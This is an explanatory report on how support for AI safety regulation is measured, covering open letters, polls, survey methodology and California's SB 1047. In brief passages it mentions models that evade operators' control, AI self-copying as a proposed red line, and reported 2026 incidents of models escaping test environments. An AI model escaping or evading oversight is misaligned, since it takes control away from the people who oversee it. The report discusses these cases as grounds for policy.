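# Support for AI safety regulation among researchers, AI workers, celebrities and the public, and how opinion on catastrophic AI risk is measured

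## Kinds of evidence about support for AI safety rules

Most AI safety bills target the few companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The bills are meant to address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, whether because someone uses a system to make a biological weapon or because people lose control of the system. How far legislators should act on that risk depends partly on what other people think, and campaigners can cite open letters with famous signatories, lists of a bill's backers, surveys of AI researchers and polls of voters. Most of this evidence is American. It varies in what it can prove, and the people who sign, endorse or answer may have quite different rules in mind when they say they want regulation.

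### What the rules ask of developers

A testing rule requires a developer to check, before releasing a model, whether it could help someone build a bioweapon or attack a power grid, or whether it evades its operators' control. Versions differ on who runs the tests and whether a bad result blocks the release. A rule on published safety plans can let the developer choose its tests, but requires it to publish which dangers it looks for and what it will do if it finds one. Under an incident reporting rule, the developer must tell an agency when something has gone seriously wrong, such as the theft of a model. Under an audit rule, an outsider checks that the developer did what it promised.

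Liability lets victims or the state sue a developer after a disaster. It need not prescribe any precaution, and instead relies on the prospect of a lawsuit to make companies careful beforehand. A pause or a ban stops work on more powerful systems, either for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition.

These demands differ greatly in how much they ask of companies. Publishing a safety plan takes some staff time and a little candour, while a ban stops a company from releasing its next product. Someone can sincerely support the plan and oppose the ban, but in a headline about "support for regulation" they will be counted the same way as someone who wants all frontier development to stop.

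Support for a policy can depend on the alternative offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling group, reports a June 2026 survey that asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%. When the choice was between the standards and the ban, however, 66% chose the standards and 21% the ban. A campaigner for a ban could accurately quote the 63%, and an opponent the 21%.

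Support for "testing" can mean support for several different proposals. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 59% supported letting government experts test models for national security risks, which the question described as already under way with the major companies. 65% supported a formal safety review before release. When asked whether such a review should be voluntary or required, 65% chose required and 22% chose voluntary.

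### What a signature, an answer or a vote costs

People who sign an open letter agree to be publicly associated with a text that someone else wrote, but they may not agree with every sentence. Readers can see who signed, but not how many people read the letter and declined. Signing takes almost no effort, though the risk to reputation ranges from trivial for a retired professor to serious for an employee whose company opposes the letter's demand.

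Endorsing a bill means backing a particular legal text, with duties and penalties, whereas letters are easy to sign partly because they are vague. An endorser may also lose allies, donors or clients who oppose the bill. Because legislators amend bills, an endorsement applies only to the draft that was endorsed. An organisation's endorsement shows what its leaders decided, possibly without consulting its members.

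Answering a survey takes respondents a few seconds and doesn't put their reputation at risk, since nobody will see their name. The main advantage of surveys is that pollsters seek people out, including those who would never write to a legislator. But a survey answer can't show how much someone cares. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% called human extinction from AI likely, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. An answer also doesn't reliably predict behaviour. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, cites work by Horowitz and colleagues, who found people consistently less willing to use autonomous AI applications than to support policies allowing them. Some respondents also have no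 opinion until they are asked.

A stated probability, such as "a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe", does not establish which policies a person supports. Someone who says 10% may think a given bill is useless, while someone who says 1% may think that risk is enough to justify a ban. People risk little by giving a number, because the event may be decades away and, in the case of extinction, nobody would be left to check the forecast.

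Votes carry the most weight but are the hardest to interpret. A legislator's vote goes on the record, can change the law, and can be used by opponents at the next election, but it may also reflect party discipline or a trade over an unrelated bill. Candidates take positions on dozens of issues, so an election result reveals almost nothing about voters' views on AI unless AI was a prominent issue in the race. A referendum on an AI rule would be clearer evidence.

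The signals that demand the most of people come from small, unusual groups, so they are a poor guide to what the population thinks. Survey answers take little effort to give, but they are a better guide if the sample is well drawn, and most of the technical difficulty is in drawing it.

### Samples, weights and silence

A pollster chooses a population, the group whose opinion is in question, and surveys a sample of it. The AI Policy Institute polled likely voters, while other pollsters interview registered voters or all adults. A percentage for one of these groups may not hold for another.

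In a probability sample every member of the population has a known chance of selection. One way to get there is to draw home addresses at random and invite the people who live at them. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, used such a panel, run by the polling company Ipsos, to question 2,015 American adults. The alternative is an opt-in panel, a pool of people who volunteered to take online surveys. Researchers turn to opt-in panels because they're cheaper and because, as AAPOR's *Data Quality Metrics for Online Samples* explains, a complete list from which to draw people with known probabilities has become very hard to obtain. (AAPOR is the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body.)

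The cheaper surveys are also less accurate. *The Accuracy of Measurements* compared American surveys on 50 measures with benchmark figures. Telephone and internet surveys of probability samples came closest to the benchmarks, mixtures of probability and opt-in samples did worse, and pure opt-in panels did worst. The ranking held even though response rates had fallen substantially since an earlier comparison.

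It is also hard to know who volunteers for online panels. In *Opt-in Online Research*, a talk to fellow pollsters, the American pollster Langer (2026) describes a panel company that told him it recruited "by invitation", which meant a banner advertisement on social media. He also cites Zhang and colleagues (2026), who checked several panels and found evidence of AI bots in 6% to 19.6% of cases, and in 41% on one panel. The AI Policy Institute bought its June 2026 sample through Cint, a marketplace that pools many panels, and Langer reports finding no details there of how those panels recruit and manage their members. In its defence, the institute points to a 2023 check in which it paid the polling company YouGov to repeat some of its questions with the same wording and got closely matching results. That is reassuring about the supplier, but YouGov also relies on volunteers, so the check could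 miss any bias that volunteers share.

Bad data probably matters little for a margin like 78% to 8%, but it can matter a lot for small shares. Dreksler and colleagues cite research by the Pew Research Center in which 4% to 7% of respondents from opt-in sources gave bogus answers that leaned systematically towards the positive. Such answers could account for almost all of a finding that 6% of people hold some startling view.

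Pollsters usually correct an unbalanced sample by weighting the answers. If women make up 52% of the population and 60% of a sample, the pollster multiplies each woman's answer by 52/60, or 0.87, and each man's by 48/40, or 1.2. Pollsters do this for several characteristics at once, and the multipliers can grow large. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a poll of 1,145 American citizens, the weights run from 0.051 to 6.551, so one respondent counted about 128 times as much as another. Weighting corrects only for the characteristics that the pollster weights on and others closely tied to them. If people who join online panels are keener on technology than other people of the same age, education and politics, the weighted result will still overstate enthusiasm for technology. For this reason, the European Survey Research Association (ESRA) objects to pollsters who defend poor-quality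 polls by calling them "representative".

Probability samples can also be biased, because many of the people selected never answer. If their opinions differ from those of the people who do, the poll has non-response bias. Suppose a pollster selects 1,000 people, half of them reply, and 70% of those who reply support a rule. True support would be 35% if everyone who didn't reply opposes the rule, and 85% if they all favour it. Neither extreme is realistic, but the range shows how much a poll's apparent precision depends on assuming that people who don't reply have similar opinions to those who do. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose that pollsters publish a "total margin of error" that includes this uncertainty. It is the square root of the largest mean squared error (the average squared distance between estimate and truth)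 that a poll could have from chance and non-response together.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, can also distort the answers people give. The AI Policy Institute asked respondents whether they agreed with three statements, including one that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and between 82% and 86% agreed. Its eight other questions on federal oversight, in which people chose between two approaches or heard arguments for and against a proposal, drew majorities of 59% to 78%. Acquiescence may account for some of that gap. It can't be the whole explanation, because the three statements covered different proposals, some of them hard to oppose, and came with no counter-argument. To separate the causes, a pollster would have to ask about the same policy in both forms.

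### The margin of error

A poll's margin of error, often "plus or minus 3 points", covers only the error that comes from random sampling. Two random samples from the same population will give slightly different answers, and the margin describes how far such answers typically fall from the true figure. For a simple random sample of n people in which a share p gives some answer, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The margin is largest when opinion splits evenly (p = 0.5), where it equals 0.98/√n, and pollsters quote that value for the whole survey. The 95% means that if a pollster drew samples repeatedly and put the proper margin around each result, about 95 in 100 of those ranges would contain the true figure.

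For the AI Policy Institute's 1,007 respondents, the margin of error would be 0.98/√1,007, or about 3.1 points, but the institute reported 4.2. The difference is probably due to weighting, which makes a sample less precise because a few heavily weighted people can move the result. Statisticians express this loss as a design effect, the factor by which the variance grows. The margin grows with the square root of the variance, so the implied design effect is (4.2/3.1)², or about 1.85 if 3.1 is left unrounded. The survey is therefore as precise as a simple random sample of about 544 people (1,007/1.85). The institute doesn't publish a design effect, so 1.85 is an inference from its sample size and reported margin.

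YouGov's 2024 poll allows the same calculation in reverse, from the design effect to the margin of error. When weights average one, a common approximation for the design effect is one plus the square of their standard deviation. YouGov gives the standard deviation as 0.858, so the design effect is about 1.74. That raises the margin from 2.9 points for a simple random sample to 3.8, which is the figure YouGov reported. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which surveyed a probability panel of 1,320 adults, reported both its design effect, 1.67, and its margin, 3.48 points.

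Other pollsters don't adjust their margins of error for the design effect. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a margin of 2.2 points for a weighted survey of 2,000 adults, which is the margin for a simple random sample of that size (0.98/√2,000). With a design effect like Annenberg's, the margin would be about 2.8 points. A reader who compared the published margins would therefore overestimate how much more precise the larger survey is.

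Estimates for subgroups are even less precise. The institute's sample contained about 339 Republicans, which gives a margin of error of 5.3 points under simple random sampling, or roughly 7 with the full sample's design effect. In that sample, 83% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats agreed with the off switch, a gap that chance alone could produce.

Opt-in polls arguably should not report such margins at all, because the formula assumes that respondents were selected at random, and people in opt-in panels volunteer. Langer quotes AAPOR's judgement that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is misleading. *AAPOR-Required Disclosure Elements* lets pollsters report the precision of a non-probability survey only if they describe the statistical model behind the figure and how they validated its assumptions. The AI Policy Institute lists its weighting variables but describes no such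 model. Some pollsters instead publish a model-based "credibility interval", but AAPOR warns the public not to rely on it as they would on a sampling margin, because the biases of volunteer samples remain. The 4.2 points are therefore best treated as a rough minimum for the survey's error.

No version of the margin of error covers errors caused by the question. Fox News notes beside its own 3-point margin that wording and question order can also influence results. A leading question put to a million randomly chosen people would produce a wrong answer with a very small margin of error.

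### The state of the research

Dreksler and colleagues also reviewed how researchers had conducted these surveys, using AI SHARE, a database that the Governance and Responsible AI Lab at Purdue University built with partners at other American universities. It holds 1,872 survey questions from 218 English-language studies published or fielded between 2014 and 2023. Of those studies, 189 measured public opinion, and the database records the sampling method for 112 of them. Only 18% of those 112 studies used probability samples. Another 39% used online samples with quotas or weights to make them more representative, and 43% used online samples with no adjustment.

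Those numbers are poor, but 174 of the 189 studies were academic papers, many of them about particular uses of AI such as self-driving cars. The count includes very few of the commercial and advocacy polls that campaigners usually quote, so the 18% can't be used to judge those polls.

The questions could also have been better. About 65% of the surveys relied on single questions, where psychologists and political scientists would often combine several into an index to reduce noise. Only 11% of questions offered a "don't know" option, and leaving it out pushes people without a view to invent one. Few researchers used validated measures, which are sets of questions tested to confirm that they capture the intended attitude consistently. The choice of term can also matter a great deal. In a 2021 survey that the review cites, support for government regulation of AI was far lower than support for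 its "careful management". Dreksler and colleagues concluded that the polls they had reviewed were not yet much use for understanding what the public thinks about the risks of AI in particular.

The questions were also spread unevenly across regions, with about three-quarters asked only of people in the Global North and fewer than a tenth only of people in the Global South. The review's summary of findings, which its authors call non-systematic, focuses on the United States and Britain.

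Few surveys tracked opinion over time. Germany had a monthly survey of 1,000 people between 2020 and 2024, and British government bodies ran several series, but the reviewers knew of no long-running American tracker. They repeated this criticism in April 2025 in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), adding that inconsistent questions make it hard to compare surveys. American pollsters have since begun to repeat their surveys. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked adults some of the same AI questions in April 2025 and March 2026, and the Annenberg centre followed a survey in the spring of 2026 with another that summer. Two surveys a year or a few months apart can show that opinion has changed, but they are too few to distinguish a trend from a reaction to that week's news.

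## Open letters signed by researchers and celebrities

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, has organised most of the well-known open letters about AI safety. It circulated the first in January 2015, at a conference in Puerto Rico. The signers recommended "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial", but did not ask for legislation or for anyone to stop their work. Max Tegmark, the physicist who runs the institute, was looking for common ground between people who feared that AI could end humanity and researchers such as Oren Etzioni, who thought press coverage was damaging their field's reputation. People from both groups signed, as did Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the founders of the AI company DeepMind.

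Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The total later reached 11,251, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters*. The signers wanted more research, and one of them, Musk, gave the institute $10 million to fund it. The institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects in its first round of grants.

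### The two letters of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's next big letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for "at least 6 months". The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose it if the companies didn't quickly agree to it. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. Fortune (2023) noted the lack of any method for verifying the pause. The institute later suggested a limit on the computation used in a training run.

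More than 1,100 people had signed the letter at launch, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's top prize, for helping to develop modern AI. The institute now lists 31,810 signatories. Bill Gates declined to sign, saying that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that a misaligned superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks) might kill everyone, thought a six-month pause was far too short. No lab paused, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025.

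In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award, as well as Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also signed, but no Meta executive did. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed.

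The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the New York Times that brevity would unite experts who might disagree on specifics. A preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) says the statement aimed to make it easier to talk about the most severe risks. It did well by that standard. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was looking at it carefully, and reporters asked the White House press secretary about it. But the signers had asked for no policy, so nobody could say whether a government had done what they wanted.

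### Red lines and superintelligence, 2025

On 22 September 2025 the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced a call for AI "red lines" in a speech at the United Nations, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that no country would allow. The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. They urged governments to reach a verifiable and enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, but left the choice of red lines to them and gave only examples, such as a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without human control. More than 200 politicians and scientists signed at the outset, including ten Nobel laureates. Within days Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected central control of AI by international bodies.

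A month later the Future of Life Institute launched another short text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports building it. The Daily Beast reported more than 2,000 signers on the first day, and the institute's count has since reached 134,015.

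Supporters have understood the prohibition in different ways, so a legislator who wanted to act on its 134,015 signatures would have to choose between their readings. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's press release for the launch; the web version carries a later date). In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) took it to oppose any step with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about, and saw no need for it to name a short-term policy. Researchers who later drafted an international agreement to carry out the prohibition expected it to delay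 superintelligence, possibly for decades.

### The letters of 2026

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute organised in March, contains more detailed demands. They include the same prohibition, compulsory testing of consumer AI products before release, and criminal liability for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. Many of its backers are organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. More than a million people had signed it by September. Employees of AI companies published their own letter in July.

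In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee advanced models. According to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, they want developers to cut models off from outside networks during tests, independent observers to supervise those tests, and a register of serious cybersecurity incidents that would eventually become public. Their immediate reason was a series of incidents in which models had escaped from test environments, including one that summer involving an OpenAI model and the AI platform Hugging Face. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He said the incidents were engineering failures and no evidence of an existential threat. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner for technology,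 replied that the EU's AI Act already gave enough protection.

### Do vague sentences attract more eminent names?

The letters differ in who would have to act on them, and in whether anyone could tell that they had.

| Letter | Who would have to act | What compliance would look like | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities, 2015 | Researchers and funders | More safety research | 11,251 |
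| Pause, March 2023 | AI labs, or else governments | No training beyond GPT-4 for six months | 31,810 |
| Extinction sentence, May 2023 | Unstated | Unstated | Over 350 at launch |
| Red lines, September 2025 | Governments | An agreement by the end of 2026 | Over 200 at launch |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | Unstated | No development until both conditions hold | 134,015 |
| Pro-Human Declaration, March 2026 | Governments and companies | New laws on testing and liability | Over 1 million |
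| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Developers and governments | Isolated tests, outside supervision, an incident register | 400 |

It seems plausible that a vague statement attracts more eminent signatories than a specific demand, and some people's choices fit this idea. Bill Gates refused to sign the pause letter in the spring of 2023 but signed the extinction statement soon afterwards. Sam Altman also signed the statement after criticising the letter. The call for red lines, which did not specify the lines, had ten Nobel laureates at launch, while the call to prohibit superintelligence had five.

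But the pause letter would also have restricted some of the people asked to sign it. A pause would have kept Altman's company, OpenAI, from training a more powerful model, whereas the sentence on extinction required nothing of it. People with less at stake seem to mind specific demands less. Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction sentence, the red lines call, the call to prohibit superintelligence and the technical demands of October 2026. The institute's press release for the prohibition mentions no head of a leading AI company among the signers, though a member of OpenAI's technical staff did sign. A vague text probably helps recruit people whom a specific demand would bind, especially company executives. There is less reason to think it attracts more eminent people in general.

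The letter with the longest list of demands in the table has the most signatures, and an institute letter on autonomous weapons drew 34,378, more than the pause letter. These totals don't settle the matter, because they depend heavily on whether the public can sign, how long the page stays open and how hard the organisers promote it. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published only names that met a certain standard, because its organisers thought a select list would carry more authority.

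### Counting signatures without counting refusals

In 2023, Hinton's and Bengio's signatures alone were enough to disprove the claim that no serious AI researcher worried about extinction. The list of signatories also put on record the views of some industry leaders who had previously voiced their concerns only in private.

The share of a profession that agrees with an open letter can't be calculated from its signatures, because organisers don't publish how many people they asked. The Center for AI Safety's list of 350 names would represent 70% of those asked if it had approached 500 people, but only 7% if it had approached 5,000. The Future of Life Institute collected hundreds of signatures for the pause letter by contacting top researchers and people in industry weeks before publication, but the number who refused or ignored the request is unknown.

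Knowing who refused to sign would help only a little in estimating what share of researchers agree with a letter, because organisers have every reason to start with people they expect to agree. A missing name is also hard to interpret. Gates thought the pause wouldn't work and Yudkowsky wanted a longer one, while other people may have feared for their jobs or never opened the email. Estimating that share would take a probability sample of researchers.

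Some signatures are fake. The pause letter leaked onto social media before its planned publication, and people maliciously added the names of others who had never signed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) acknowledges this and assures readers that the names "on top of the list" are genuine, which leaves some doubt about the rest. The institute now checks every signer's email address, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review each entry. It labels a signature "verified" only after contacting the person directly or finding a public declaration by them. The Center for AI Safety made signers confirm a work address.

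An email check proves that someone controls an address, but not that they hold the job they claim. The institute counted over 1,800 chief executives among the first signers of the pause letter, but anyone who runs a one-person company can use that title. The totals can also be hard to reconcile. Two students who studied the letter put its signatures at over 50,000 within two months, while the institute's page lists 31,810. The larger figure may include names that had not passed the checks. An earlier total for the superintelligence statement, 71,390, included 5,000 names from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, so people who signed both may have been counted twice unless the institute compared the lists.

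### Why people signed the pause letter

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and nearly every early signer connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions (a 26% response rate) and interviewed 21 people. The paper was coursework and was not peer reviewed, and they warn that the sample is tiny and biased.

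Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed had expected one. Doubting that a pause would happen is different from opposing it, and Struckman and Kupiec report that "many interviewees truly identified with" the call. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought a pause particularly wise, and an anonymous signer could hardly think of a moment in history when a six-month delay would have made things worse. "More than a few" others thought it unrealistic or the wrong step. The closest thing to a count comes from a written form, on which signers who had no time for an interview rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that an AI moratorium was necessary. Struckman and Kupiec chart the answers, but the question mentions neither six months nor GPT-4, so even strong agreement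 would not amount to endorsing the letter's literal demand.

Some signers disagreed with much more of the letter than the length of the pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, objected to both the request and the reasons given for it. One anonymous signer had not read the whole text. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. Many worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs or the concentration of power in a few companies.

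They signed anyway, to draw attention to the risks. Reiner thought the letter would help companies justify being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach regulators, since "a thousand signatures won't make a difference". Joe Kwon, who works on making models more reliable, would have been content if the letter only made the public aware of the risks. They all wanted AI development to slow down in some way, and none would have left it entirely to the free market.

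The signers disagreed about regulation. Perilli wanted access to the data and methods behind new models, but didn't want OpenAI to stop its work. James Koppel, a software researcher, considered anything more powerful than GPT-4 unsafe to develop, arguing that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be too high. Vardi, despite his objections to the text, raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear weapons. Not all signers supported a six-month pause, and those who rejected it didn't necessarily want something milder.

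Signers with reservations may have been more likely to reply, in which case the interviews would exaggerate the disagreement. But some other signers also expressed reservations in public. Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, signed but said he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea. Bengio, by contrast, explicitly backed the pause at a press conference.

### Celebrities

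Celebrities were central to the 2025 statement on superintelligence. Signers from politics included the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. The actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the musician will.i.am also signed. Religious signers included the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, a papal adviser on AI. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan signed too, and received much of the press coverage.

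Hardin collects the reasons several of them gave. Fry argued that superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. Moore called building it immoral, dangerous and unnecessary. Robinson feared for the foundations of "our common humanity", while Harry wanted AI to serve people instead of replacing them. Gordon-Levitt complained about systems that imitate humans, "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising. Those are objections to products that companies already sell or could soon sell, and a prohibition on superintelligence would not affect most of them.

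The institute said it wanted to create "common knowledge" of the opposition to a rush to superintelligence, so that people who held this view would know that others held it too. A politician who has private doubts about AI may keep quiet for fear of being the only one, and seeing both Bannon and Rice on the list reduces that fear. The organisers also hoped that Bannon and Beck would appeal to Trump's movement at a time when his White House was trying to loosen limits on AI, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. Celebrities have no special knowledge of whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so their signatures are not evidence about the risk. The signatures show that opposition to superintelligence exists on both the left and the right, but not how common it is. The institute released a poll alongside the statement to argue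 that it is common.

In the autumn of 2026 a group of online video creators, including Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt, began to recruit signers directly. Their statement, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels, and signers are asked for a postcode so that their names can go to their own representatives. The campaign advertises that its creators have more than 300 million subscribers, which measures its potential audience rather than agreement with the statement. People who follow several of the channels may be counted more than once.

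### Objections to the letters

Some critics believe that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. The pause letter cited a paper on the dangers of language models, and three of the paper's four authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, then criticised the letter. Mitchell argued that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people did not have. The Future of Life Institute replied that it also cared about discrimination and misinformation, and that the two concerns were not mutually exclusive. Hendrycks defended the extinction sentence in the same way, saying that societies can manage several risks at once.

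That is true in principle, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, because legislators and journalists have limited time and extinction draws more attention than a biased hiring tool. The complaint applies better to the one-sentence extinction statement than to the pause letter, which also mentions propaganda and job losses. Many of the signers Struckman and Kupiec contacted signed because they were concerned about current harms.

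Other critics saw the warning as publicity for the industry, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. The institute replied that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match people at almost any task, but that the consequences would be profound if it was right. This defends the warning but doesn't rule out that company executives repeated it for commercial reasons, a suspicion that is harder to sustain against academics with nothing to sell.

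The more serious charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own rules to its advantage, for instance by securing licence requirements that large companies can afford and small rivals can't. The timing of the extinction statement encouraged this suspicion, because Altman had appeared before a Senate hearing on AI two weeks earlier. A photograph of his appearance accompanied the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). Because the statement names no rule, an executive can also sign it and then lobby for whichever rules suit his company.

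The charge fits the pause letter less well. The institute stressed that the pause would affect only the few developers able to train such large models, so it would have held back the leading companies. Their competitors might have gained, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, later that year. But the institute thought six months would be too short for anyone to catch up.

Even if some executives signed for selfish reasons, the risk might still be real, and their motives aren't evidence of why the professors on the same list signed. A company's response to proposed binding rules is better evidence of whether it wants them. California's legislature proposed such rules in 2024 in a bill called SB 1047, and supporters and opponents wrote letters about that too.

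## Who endorsed and who opposed California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By the time Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, AI researchers, AI company employees, Hollywood actors and members of Congress had endorsed or opposed it.

### What the bill required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to AI models whose training cost over $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Academics who supported the bill wrote in their *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* that no then-existing model had used that much computing. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

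SB 1047 required developers to take several steps before training a covered model: protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan, leaving out trade secrets and other sensitive details. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and they could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. The bill protected whistleblowers and laid the groundwork for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

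The attorney general could seek a penalty for a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later ones it was 30%. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. The state could also claim damages. A developer that had taken reasonable care would not be liable, even if its model contributed to a disaster.

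The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reports that in August Wiener dropped a planned new agency, removed the threat of perjury charges against developers and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. A copy of the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final votes as 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. Votes against the bill in the Senate rose from one to nine even though Wiener had softened it, perhaps because its opponents had spent the summer campaigning.

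Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. He objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would hold a large model to strict standards even when someone used it for basic tasks. Wiener replied that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that he would have welcomed these criticisms while he could still amend it. His reply appears in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a press release from the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode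 Justice and Economic Security California Action.

### The supporters

The academics' letter has 81 signers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They say they have "differing views about the bill and the risks it would address", but all of them wanted Newsom to sign it. The 2023 extinction statement expressed a shared concern about AI risk but didn't endorse a law, so the letter is more useful to a governor deciding whether to sign one.

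The academics argued that voluntary promises were not enough. At a summit in Seoul, AI companies had committed to assess their models for severe risks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not reduce sufficiently. The academics welcomed these commitments but expected commercial pressure to weaken them, and thought careful companies would fall behind careless ones. They argued that liability would counteract this. Some opponents wanted to hold only a model's users responsible for harm. The academics agreed that users should be responsible too, but pointed out that holding users responsible would do little to stop criminals.

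In September, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter supporting the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* put the number at around 120, and Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* at 113. The signers warned that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain, and called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers. They included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at Elon Musk's company xAI.

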